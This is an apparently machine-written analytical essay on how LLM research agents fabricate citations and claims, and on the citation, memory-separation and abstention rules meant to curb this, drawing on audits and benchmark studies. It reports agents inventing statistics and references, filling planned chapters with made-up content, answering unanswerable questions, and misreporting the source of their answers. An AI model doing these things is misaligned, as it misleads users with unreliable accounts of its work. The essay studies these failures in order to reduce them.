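# Citation requirements and abstention thresholds as controls on fabrication by LLM research agents

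## What research agents fabricate and which rules are meant to prevent it

A research agent is a system in which a language model plans, searches and reads over many steps, then answers a user's question with a report that includes links. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and there are open-source versions. Some claims in these reports have no source, and readers can't distinguish them from sourced claims by the prose alone.

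A fabrication is a claim, quotation or reference that none of the agent's sources support, even if it is true. A correct figure that the model remembered but presented as something it had read is therefore a fabrication, while a wrong figure that the agent copied accurately from a newspaper is not.

Designers try to reduce fabrication with three rules. The first forbids any factual claim without a source. The second separates parametric knowledge (what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up) from retrieved facts (statements found in a document the agent fetched during the current run). The third is abstention, which means the agent declines to answer, or to state a claim, when its uncertainty passes a set level. These rules do different jobs, and a system can eliminate every broken link while making just as many false statements as before.

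### Invented references in published papers

The largest counts of invented references come from papers that people wrote and submitted, not from agents' output. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers". Their program extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). It then compared the record for each identifier with what the paper had cited. After some filtering, it searched four databases for the mismatched references and counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes these steps and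 reports that 91% of the program's flags were correct.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

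In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central and measured how many titles they could not match to any known work. Some titles had always failed to match because of parsing errors or obscure venues, but that share stayed roughly level until late 2022. They attribute the excess since then to language models. Their data end in August 2025. Assuming the trend held to December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for the year. Because they estimate this total from the excess, they cannot identify which individual citations were hallucinated.

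Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their fabrication rates there differ about twentyfold. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references in August 2025. The Lancet letter's rate for late 2025, divided by the roughly 39 references it checked per paper, is about 0.013%. One likely reason for the gap is that an invented title usually has no PubMed identifier, so the Lancet program would have excluded the reference before checking it. The letter's validation also never estimated how many fabrications the program missed, as Practical Neurology notes.

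Neither figure is an error rate for research agents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that neither audit ties any particular citation to a language model, and in both cases a human author had a chance to check the tool's output before it reached the journal. Both audits also count only citations to works that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real works for claims they do not make is more common and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, takes much the same view in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

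### One query through the agent's loop

Suppose a user asks a research agent how many biomedical papers the Lancet audit found with fabricated references, and how many of those references AI wrote. The answer to the first question is 2,810, but the second has no answer because the audit could not determine what caused the fabrication. The audit lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes.

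Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, model an agent's run as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing that continues until the final report. For example, the instructions in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), which describes a platform for human annotation of such agents, allow the model to plan the report in its first turn, search the web, draft or revise the report, summarize everything so far, or output the final text.

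For this query, the plan would probably hold two sub-questions, the number of papers and AI's share of the references. That plan is already wrong because it assumes somebody measured the share. Plans also do harm when an agent sticks to them after hitting an obstacle. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures from about 1,000 agent reports. In one case, Perplexity's agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters for a review of corrosion inhibitors, then could not reach the bibliographic databases the review depended on. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with text the model generated itself.

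The instruction in *Deep Research Comparator* tells the model to search if it considers that it lacks some knowledge, which leaves the decision to the model. If the model doesn't search because it considers its knowledge sufficient, it writes the report from parametric knowledge, and nothing in the text shows this. If the report covers an audit from May 2026 and the model was trained before then, what it writes about the audit is a guess.

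If the agent does search, it may well find news stories instead of the letter, and the stories give different figures. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* confuses papers with references and opens with a figure of more than 4,000 papers, but later puts the fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers. Retraction Watch gives 4,406 references where the other accounts give 4,046. So the agent can read carefully and still pick up a wrong number. It can also find the right document and not use it. In another case from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, Google's Gemini agent cited a paper on the wear of contact strips on a Guangzhou metro line but based its market estimate on a replacement rate for high-speed trains.

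The agent then takes notes. In the *Deep Research Comparator* setup, these notes replace the earlier history, so in later turns the model works from them instead of the pages. If the note on the audit omits that the cause is unknown, the qualification is lost for the rest of the run unless the agent reopens the page. Early errors therefore matter more. Zhan and colleagues traced which errors led to further errors, and in runs of Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the originating errors occurred in the first third of the run.

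An agent can also fabricate while writing the report. When a sentence needs a number or a section needs a case study, the model can make one up. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator that assembles the other agents' notes into the final report may never have seen the source pages. Topaz told CBS News that a fake reference gets into a human author's paper when the author asserts something and then asks an AI tool for a citation to support it. This happened to one of his own papers, and several layers of peer review missed the reference before an editor caught it. An agent that drafts first and attaches sources afterwards works in the same order. In the catalogue of 14 failure types by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the most common type, at 19% of all failures, was professional-looking but unsupported content, such as made-up methods or data. They call it "strategic content fabrication", though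 a count of failures can't establish that the fabrication was strategic.

### Five failures and three rules

What comes out at the end can be wrong in five ways, and the query about the audit can produce all of them.

The agent may invent a reference, such as a follow-up study by Topaz. Invented references are hard to spot by eye. In one urology paper from the Lancet audit, 18 of 30 checked references did not exist, and CIDRAP reports that each of the 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists.

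An agent can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. For example, it writes that AI produced all 4,046 references and links to the Lancet letter. The link works, but the letter lists AI as one possible cause among several. Zhan and colleagues call this misattribution, and they include cases where another document the agent retrieved would have supported the claim. They reserve "fabrication" for claims that nothing in the run supports. All six agents they tested made both kinds of error.

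Even a true claim needs a source. If an agent correctly writes that the audited papers date from January 2023 onwards but gives no link, the reader can't tell the claim from a guess, and an auditor has to redo the research to confirm it.

Copying a false claim accurately from a bad source is almost the reverse. For example, an agent writes that more than 4,000 papers contained invented references and cites CBS News, whose story opens with that claim.

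Finally, the agent may answer a question that has no answer, here by giving a figure for AI's share. Zhan and colleagues built 25 questions of this kind by changing one condition in a solvable question until nothing satisfied it, and then spent about half an hour on each to confirm that no answer existed. Gemini's agent recognized none of the 25 as unanswerable, and OpenAI's recognized 28%. Salesforce's open-source agent managed 80%, which sounds impressive until one sees that it got none of the 25 answerable questions right. Its usual response to either kind was to report that it had found no answer. (The answerable questions were hard ones, chosen because they had tripped up other agents.)

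The three rules bear on these failures very unevenly:

| Failure | Source for every claim | Memory kept apart | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Catches it if something checks that the work exists | Helps, since the reference comes from no fetched document | Little effect |
| Real source, wrong claim | Catches it only if something compares the claim with the source's text | Little effect | Little effect |
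| True claim, no source | Forces the agent to find a source or cut the claim | Lets the claim stand, marked as remembered | No effect if the model is rightly confident |
| False claim copied from a bad source | No effect | No effect: the claim really was retrieved | Helps only if the agent notices that sources conflict |
| Answer where none exists | Helps, since no source supports the answer | Little effect | The main remedy |

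The comparison in the second row is a support check, which tests whether the text of a cited source supports the claim. The copied error passes because the source contains the same error. A citation rule therefore makes claims traceable, but ensures they are true only as far as their sources are. Traceability is still useful, because a reader who doubts "more than 4,000 papers" can follow the link to CBS News, find the other figure further down the page, and see where the mistake began. An unsourced sentence gives the reader no way to do this.

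### Four measures and a worked example

The rules act on different failures, so one score cannot show whether they work. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. For abstention, coverage is the share of questions answered, or of claims stated, rather than declined, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. Raising the threshold t, the probability of being correct above which the agent may answer, reduces coverage in exchange for lower selective risk. All four measures depend on what counts as a claim, which is usually the smallest statement in a report that can be checked as true or false by itself.

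Suppose an agent considers twelve claims for a short report. It declines to state two because they are too uncertain and states the other ten, all of which need a citation. Eight have one citation each and two have none. Six of the eight citations support their claims, one leads to a page that does not exist, and one leads to a real page about something else. Three of the ten claims are false. Two of these are among the four claims without a supporting citation, and the third has a supporting citation but repeats an error in the source.

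The designer now tries two repairs, each on the original draft. The first is a program that removes dead links but leaves the sentences unchanged. The second deletes every claim that fails the support check, along with its citation.

| Version of the report | Citation recall | Citation precision | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
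| Dead link stripped | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Removing the dead link eliminates the report's only fabricated link but leaves the same number of unsupported claims and false statements. Deleting the four unsupported claims helps much more, but two of them were true, and the report is now 40% shorter. Both citation scores are then 100%, although one in six of the remaining claims is still false.

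## Writing a rule that every factual claim needs a source

A citation rule can be as short as one sentence. Times Higher Education published a sample prompt for literature reviews whose first rule is "Only cite articles that you are confident exist in peer-reviewed journals." If the model isn't certain, the prompt tells it to write that it cannot verify the reference. The accompanying advice also recommends asking for DOIs (permanent identifiers that publishers register for papers) and word-for-word quotations, and leaves the final check of every reference to the review's author.

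That may do for a scholar who really will check. As a control on a research agent it is weak, because it covers the references the model gives but not the statements that need one, so a report with no references at all would comply. It also depends on the model recognizing which papers exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, gave each of 13 models 100 bibliographic entries, half valid and half invalid, and asked which were real. The models averaged 38% correct, when guessing would have scored about 50%. (The entries were hard ones, since the invalid half had all appeared in published conference papers.)

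The idea of making a model cite its sources is older than research agents. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web through a text interface and collected quotations so that human raters could judge its answers without redoing the research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations and could decline to answer. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that automatically scores citation recall and precision, and much later work has kept those two measures. OpenAI and DeepMind trained their models to cite, but a designer who builds an agent on someone else's model usually controls only the prompt and the surrounding code, so the wording of the citation rule matters more.

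### Which statements need a source

A rule that every factual claim needs a source is incomplete unless it defines which sentences count as factual claims. Evaluators often let a model decide this. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used a model to judge whether each sentence in an agent's report needed a citation and discarded the ones that didn't. This works for scoring, but an agent that applies the same loose test to its own draft can exempt claims it has no source for.

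The exemption most open to abuse is the one for common knowledge, such as the fact that PubMed indexes biomedical papers. A model has no separate record of what most readers know, so in practice the exemption probably covers anything the model recalls fluently, including things it recalls wrongly. It is safer to define exemptions by type of statement. The agent may leave out a citation when it restates the user's question, explains how it uses a term, or describes the structure of the report. Numbers, dates, names, quotations, comparisons and statements of cause need a source however familiar they are. This rule adds a few pointless citations for well-known dates.

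Calculated figures need different treatment because they may not appear in any source. An agent that has read about the Lancet audit can divide 4,046 fabricated references by 2,810 papers and report an average of 1.4 per affected paper. A support check that searches the letter for "1.4" may reject this correct sentence. The rule should therefore require the agent to cite each input and show the calculation. This also exposes incorrect inputs. An agent that used Retraction Watch's figure of 4,406 would get 1.6, and a reader who could see the division would know which number to question.

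When an agent makes an inference, the error is usually a misplaced citation. For example, an agent might infer from the timing of the rise in invented references that AI tools caused most of it, then cite the letter for that conclusion, although the letter supports only the timing. The rule should require the agent to cite sources for its premises and label the conclusion as an inference.

### Sentence or single claim

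Agents usually put citations at the ends of sentences. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, point out that a sentence may mix supported and unsupported information, but that splitting it into the smallest possible units often removes the context needed to check them. For example, a reader can check "The rate rose to 56.9" only if they know which rate, in which audit, and per how many papers. The paper therefore uses short statements that stand alone and carry just enough context for a clear verdict.

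Hirsch and colleagues found a real case of the mixed sentence. One agent cited a PwC press release for a sentence saying that the accounting firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The press release gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent did not cite. The sentence satisfies a rule that each sentence needs a relevant citation, but a rule that each claim needs a source would require a second citation or a second sentence.

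Sentence-level scoring can also be lenient. Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge model a prompt, adapted from earlier work, that defines a statement as "fully supported" if the documents support most of its information. A long sentence with one invented detail could therefore pass. It is better for the agent's own instructions to require support for each claim and let the agent split sentences to meet this requirement, which also tends to make the report easier to audit.

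### What counts as a source

The loosest definition of a source is any reference the model can write down. A much stricter definition includes only documents whose text the agent fetched during the current run. Ordinary code can enforce the stricter definition by logging every address the agent fetches and rejecting citations to any other. Hirsch and colleagues did this when they scored reports, because agents do invent web addresses.

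Even requiring sources to be "fetched in this run" leaves loopholes in a system of several agents. AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, gives its orchestrator a numbered registry of addresses and titles. The orchestrator can cite an entry because the title sounds right, without having seen the page's text. The search service that AI-Q uses also returns a machine-written summary of the top results for each query. Hirsch and colleagues found a mistake of content or citation in 62.0% of the sentences they sampled from those summaries, compared with a mistake rate of 3.8% for extracts copied from a single page. Final reports from MS-Agent, an open-source system from ModelScope, sometimes cite the identifiers of internal notes that the reader cannot open.

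A title, a search engine's generated answer and another agent's note should not count as sources, though all of them can point the agent to a page that does. If the agent remembers a relevant paper but can't read it because of a paywall, the rule prevents it from using the paper as evidence. It could still mention the paper with a provenance label marking it as remembered and unread.

### When to attach the citation

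An agent can cite while it writes, collect quotations before it writes, or finish a draft and look for sources afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for evidence-based text generation, found that 58% of the methods that draw on external documents retrieve first and then write. Another 18% generate the answer first and retrieve evidence later. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that citing in a single pass takes little computation but relies on the model following the citation format exactly, while tracing sources afterwards needs a second round of computation.

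*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On ALCE, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, while its counterpart for citing during writing included 37%. On FEVER, a dataset for checking individual factual claims, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness (a combined score of precision and recall) but included only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the expected citations. Two library annotators judged samples of the output. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. At least one citation was fabricated or came from outside the collection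 in 37% of the outputs cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing.

Saxena and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications add citations after writing by default and reserve citing during writing for strict claim verification. I think designers should treat that recommendation with caution, because the methods differ in more than timing. The most elaborate method for citing after writing retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies the citations it attaches, and those extra steps should probably make it do well at either stage. Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

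Another problem, described by Topaz, is asserting something first and then asking for a reference to fit. A second pass that can only add citations will tend to cite the closest match, however weak. Drafting first is much less dangerous if that pass can also delete or weaken claims.

If an agent collects quotations first, a program can check them by exact string matching. Hirsch and colleagues applied this check to their own judge model, which had to copy the passages that supported a sentence character for character. The code rejected any passage it couldn't find in the document and made the model try again. An agent can work under the same constraint if it must fill a list of copied passages before it writes a claim. A quotation can still mislead when it leaves out its context. The mistake rates for extracts, 3.8% for AI-Q and 6.4% for MS-Agent, measure this problem.

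### What to do with a claim that has no source

When the search for a source fails, the agent can delete the claim, keep it and mark it as unsourced, or tell the user that it found nothing. Deleting is the right default for claims the agent volunteered. If the user asked for the fact, deleting it silently is a poor choice, because the user can't tell whether the search failed or the agent skipped the question.

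All of this assumes that a model told to write only from its sources can do so. He and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of claims, free of duplicates and contradictions, and asking for a text that added nothing to it. In the version closest to writing a research report, the model could leave claims out. GPT-4o did best. On average, the list supported 90.2% of the claims in its texts, but only 67.7% of the texts had no unsupported claims. These models date from 2024 and current ones may well do better, but a folder of web pages is also much harder to work from than a list like this.

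The headline figure, that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs, comes from a harder version of the test in which the text had to include every claim on the list. A text could fail just by omitting a claim, so the 70% overstates how often models add unsupported claims.

The models scored worst when the supplied claims contradicted what they had learned in training, as in a biography that credited Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's combined score for additions and omissions fell from 94.0 to 74.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1 to 1.0, mostly because it refused to write falsehoods. Refusing is defensible in the Wilde case, but a research agent may face the same conflict when a new paper overturns an old result, and it should then follow the paper over its training.

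Training helps models keep to their sources. He et al. tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stick to supplied claims, and the share of its claims with support rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, above GPT-4o. However, only 52.9% of its texts had no unsupported claims, a lower share than GPT-4o's. To check that the tuned model wasn't just pasting the list of claims into its answers, they compared it with a program that did. The program kept to the sources perfectly, but a separate model that graded how well the texts followed their instructions gave it 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for the tuned model.

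### A weak and a strong version

A weak rule often looks demanding:

> Support your statements with citations to reliable, recent sources. Include at least ten references, with authors, year and DOI.

A strong rule is longer, mainly because it has to settle the choices above:

The rule should define a source as a document whose text the agent has read in the current run, which excludes titles, search-engine summaries, other agents' notes and the agent's own memory. Before writing a claim, the agent should copy the passage that supports it, record which document the passage came from, and word the claim no more strongly than the passage. Each claim should be followed directly by a citation, and if a sentence makes two claims, the agent should cite both or split the sentence. Numbers, dates, names, quotations, comparisons and causes always need a source, but restating the question, explaining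 terms and describing the report's structure do not. For a calculation, the agent should cite every input and show the working. For an inference, it should cite the premises and word the conclusion as an inference. If it has no passage for a claim, it should search again. If that fails, it should delete the claim or, if the user asked for it, write that it found no source. The rule should set no minimum number of references and should allow an empty list.

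Each agent that writes text needs its own version of the rule. If a researcher agent hands over notes without citations, the orchestrator must either drop the information or break the rule. If the orchestrator sees only the notes, item 1 also requires the researcher to send the copied passages with them.

Other instructions in the prompt may conflict with this rule, so they are worth checking. For example, AI-Q's orchestrator has a standing instruction to fall back on best-effort analysis when the search tools return too little, which comes close to encouraging it to write from memory.

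### Demanding references the model does not have

Item 7 is in the citation rule because a model without the right documents can still invent references when asked for them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited 69,557 citations from 10 commercial models and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were hallucinated, depending on the model. None of the models gave citations unless the prompt asked for them, so some of the invented references in circulation exist only because somebody asked for references.

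In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against three scholarly databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, and looser prompts with more unsupported conceptual claims. The stricter wording seems to have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, so a designer who counted only bad references would have judged the looser prompt safer. The evidence is limited because the study averaged only nine documents per system, and "stricter" can mean several things.

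In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 questions under five sets of instructions, with no search tool, and used a program to look up the resulting 17,443 citations. When the prompt only asked for five references, the program could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations as real and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When the prompt also required the references to come from a set range of publication years, typically the last five, those figures fell to 11.9% and 1.9%.

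The models nearly always obeyed the restriction. At most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside the window, so a check that the references are recent would have passed almost everything. (The program left many citations undecided. When people checked 35 of those by hand, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.)

Asking for more references did not have the same effect. Requesting a survey with eight references instead of five raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references from 38.1% to 47.5%, made no clear difference to GPT-4o's, and lowered the share for both small open models. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. Accuracy seems to fall when a prompt demands more than the model remembers, which happens soonest with recent work. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the share of invalid references rose with the stated publication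 year, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025.

The 13 models in that benchmark invented between 14.2% and 94.9% of their references, but the prompt required an exact number of references, forbade an empty list and allowed no explanations or apologies. A model that could name only six suitable papers wasn't allowed to stop at six. Xu and colleagues never varied this part of the prompt, so they can't show how much of the fabrication it caused. When they turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average invalid rate barely changed, from 52.7% to 54.8%. However, they controlled both through a third-party service and warn that this may not reflect the vendors' own search tools. An agent's designer therefore can't rely on enabling search alone, and the code has to confirm that the agent opened the pages it cites.

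### Where citations go wrong when the agent does search

Hirsch and colleagues studied systems that had searched and still produced badly cited reports. They ran 20 queries from DeepResearch Bench, a standard set of research tasks, on the top three systems on its open-source leaderboard in May 2026. Citation recall was 58.7% for first-placed AI-Q, 28.5% for second-placed MS-Agent and 7.1% for third-placed TrajectoryKit.

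They then asked which agent inside each system had caused each failure. Their test takes one sentence and compares it with everything the agent that wrote it had received, on the assumption that those inputs were sound. It can end in four kinds of error:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of material that arrived without a citation.
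- **Uncited output:** the inputs had citations, and the agent dropped them all. AI-Q's orchestrator did this when it paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link to the letter.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but not all the ones the sentence needs, as with PwC's 0.5%.

A judge model (GPT-5 mini) first copies out the input passages that support the sentence. If they don't cover it, the judge labels the sentence a hallucination. It then sets aside passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose citations also appear in the sentence and checks again. If the sentence passes every check, the method clears the agent that wrote it and moves back to whichever agent wrote the supporting passages, continuing until it finds an error or reaches an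 original document.

To validate the method, Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q with the same labels. Two annotators judged each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the human labels in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The two annotators' kappa with each other before arbitration was not much higher, at 0.71. The method also picked the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences. This is good enough to show where most errors begin, but about one label in four is open to dispute, and nobody repeated the check on the other two systems.

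| System | Citation recall | Errors in the final report that began at the orchestrator | Errors in the final report that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for most of the errors in the final report, although it has one of the lower error rates in the system. Of its sampled sentences, 30.9% had a mistake, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents that feed it. But the orchestrator writes the final text, and many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's own errors were citation errors, which a better-worded rule might fix.

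TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that don't contain them. All its agents run on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two systems use stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength explains the difference in errors better than system design does, but they didn't test this by swapping models. If they are right, a citation rule will help less with a weak model, which can follow the citation format and still make up the number.

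### One added sentence

Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q separately, each on all 50 of the benchmark's English queries. In the first, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, directly after the instruction about best-effort analysis: "However, do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." In the second, they left the prompt alone and gave the orchestrator the raw extracts from the pages cited in the researchers' notes instead of the notes themselves.

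| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Sentence added | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| Notes replaced with extracts | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and the quality score comes from RACE, the benchmark's grading method. Gaining five points of recall from one sentence, with no loss of quality, would be worthwhile, but these numbers don't establish the increase, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial. If the two versions had answered different queries, the standard error of the 5.1-point difference would be about 5 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −5 to +15.

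Both versions answered the same queries, so the proper analysis is to test whether the average per-query difference is above zero. That could give a much narrower interval, because a query that is hard for one version is probably hard for the other. The published results give only the separate standard errors and no paired test. By my arithmetic, the two versions' scores would have to correlate at about 0.75 across queries for the gain to pass the usual 5% test. That is possible, but readers can't check it from the table.

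Both repairs raised recall by about the same amount, but the two results are not fully independent evidence because they share one baseline. An unlucky baseline run would inflate both gains equally. The unchanged system scored 58.7% on the first 20 queries and 64.5% on all 50, a bigger difference than either repair made. The best-supported gain in the table is the 6.5 points of precision from the raw extracts, at about 1.8 standard errors even without pairing.

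Recall can also rise because the agent deletes unsupported claims, as in the worked example with twelve claims. The table doesn't count the claims in each report, so it doesn't show whether AI-Q found more sources or made fewer claims. The steady quality score suggests that it didn't remove much of substance from the reports.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that remained after they added the sentence. The orchestrator's share fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and citation errors fell from about 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors. Both drops are what one would expect if the sentence worked as intended, which is some evidence that the gain is real. But hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's errors. Combining these shares with the recall figures gives roughly nine hallucinated sentences by the orchestrator per hundred that needed a citation, both before and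 after the change. The estimate is rough because the original shares come from 20 queries and the recall figures from 50. It suggests that the added sentence made the orchestrator better at citing what it had read, but that the orchestrator still invented about as much as before.

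## Keeping remembered knowledge apart from retrieved facts

Under the strong citation rule, the agent's own memory does not count as a source. To enforce this rule, a designer has to know whether the agent read or remembered each claim. This is hard because the same model writes both kinds of claim in the same prose.

Suppose an agent fetches a page about *The Dark Knight* and writes that the film came out in 2008. The page gives the year, but the year also appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model might have written the same sentence without the page. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when document and memory agree, the output alone can't show which one the model used. They compared the internal states of nine open models with and without a document in context. The difference predicted fairly well whether the document had been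 in the training data, with scores from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this only shows that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a designer who rents a model usually lacks.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

It would be simpler to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what a model's reply to that question depends on. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the answer and the second question, they edited the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for the text processed so far.

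Deleting the document from the cache, or swapping in a different one, never changed the model's report of where its answer came from. Replacing the cached state of the question and answer, while leaving the document in place, did change it. The replacement state came from another run with the same wording but a different document, and the report then matched that run every time. After such a swap, a model with only an irrelevant sentence in its context would claim that its answer came from the document.

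This doesn't prove that such reports are usually wrong, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs where the original answer and report came out as expected and did not measure how accurate the reports are in general. They showed that the report depends on a trace left over from answering, and that the model doesn't reread the document to produce it. A research agent may well have lost that trace by the time anyone asks. If notes have replaced the earlier history, or an orchestrator is rewriting another agent's text, only the words are left. A designer who wants the model's own account should therefore collect it when the model writes the claim.

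*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that six Gemma and Llama models identified the source of an item almost perfectly in single trials, but after a delay were more accurate on items they had been given than on items they had generated.

### Finding a source for something already believed

A model can also answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote. Checking whether the document supports the statement tests only the second condition.

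The experiment used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model first answered questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a passage unrelated to the claim, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that claim in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

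The 57% figure comes from one model and one variant of the test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated that variant on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control run without the planted words. The planted words led the model to cite the document containing them for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a set of web texts. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

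Part of the gap between 57% and 15% may come from the citation format. Command R+ can attach several documents to one statement, so it can add a citation without dropping another, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one per sentence. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. (The test would probably have caught a change of seven percentage points, but not one of two.)

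Neither experiment proves that the answers came from memory. A model could take the answer from the Ledger article and still give the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the cartoon passage does contain the claim's words once they are planted there, so citing it may count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The tests do show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage.

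A model that searches for a source to support a claim it remembers is likely to pass over pages that contradict the claim, and then the search can't correct it. If the source does support the claim, a reader might reasonably not care whether the model started from the claim or the source.

### Four ways to build the separation

The strictest design forbids the model from using parametric knowledge and tells it to answer only from the retrieved documents. This takes little effort to implement, and code can reject any claim without a source. But the agent can't answer when the search fails, and some models refuse too readily when the documents are irrelevant. The ban also doesn't remove anything from the model's weights, so an agent that may write only cited claims will tend to attach the nearest citation to a claim it remembers.

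A second design lets the agent include claims from memory if they are labeled as such. This keeps answers that the search missed, and readers can see which claims to doubt. But someone has to assign the labels correctly, and readers have to notice them.

The third option is to draft from memory and then look for sources. This makes good use of what the model knows, because the draft suggests what to search for. But Wallat and colleagues regard citations added this way as unfaithful by design, because the documents were not used to produce the answer. Drafting first also makes the model less likely to revise its answer, as the experiments on knowledge conflicts discussed below show, so the second pass must be able to delete claims.

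In the fourth design, one step extracts passages and a separate step writes from those passages alone. Every retrieved claim then has a passage that an auditor can look up. The writing step can still draw on the model's memory, though, and it can't recover a qualification that the extraction step left out. It also requires an extra round of model calls. For most research agents this is probably the best starting point, with labelled memory as an exception.

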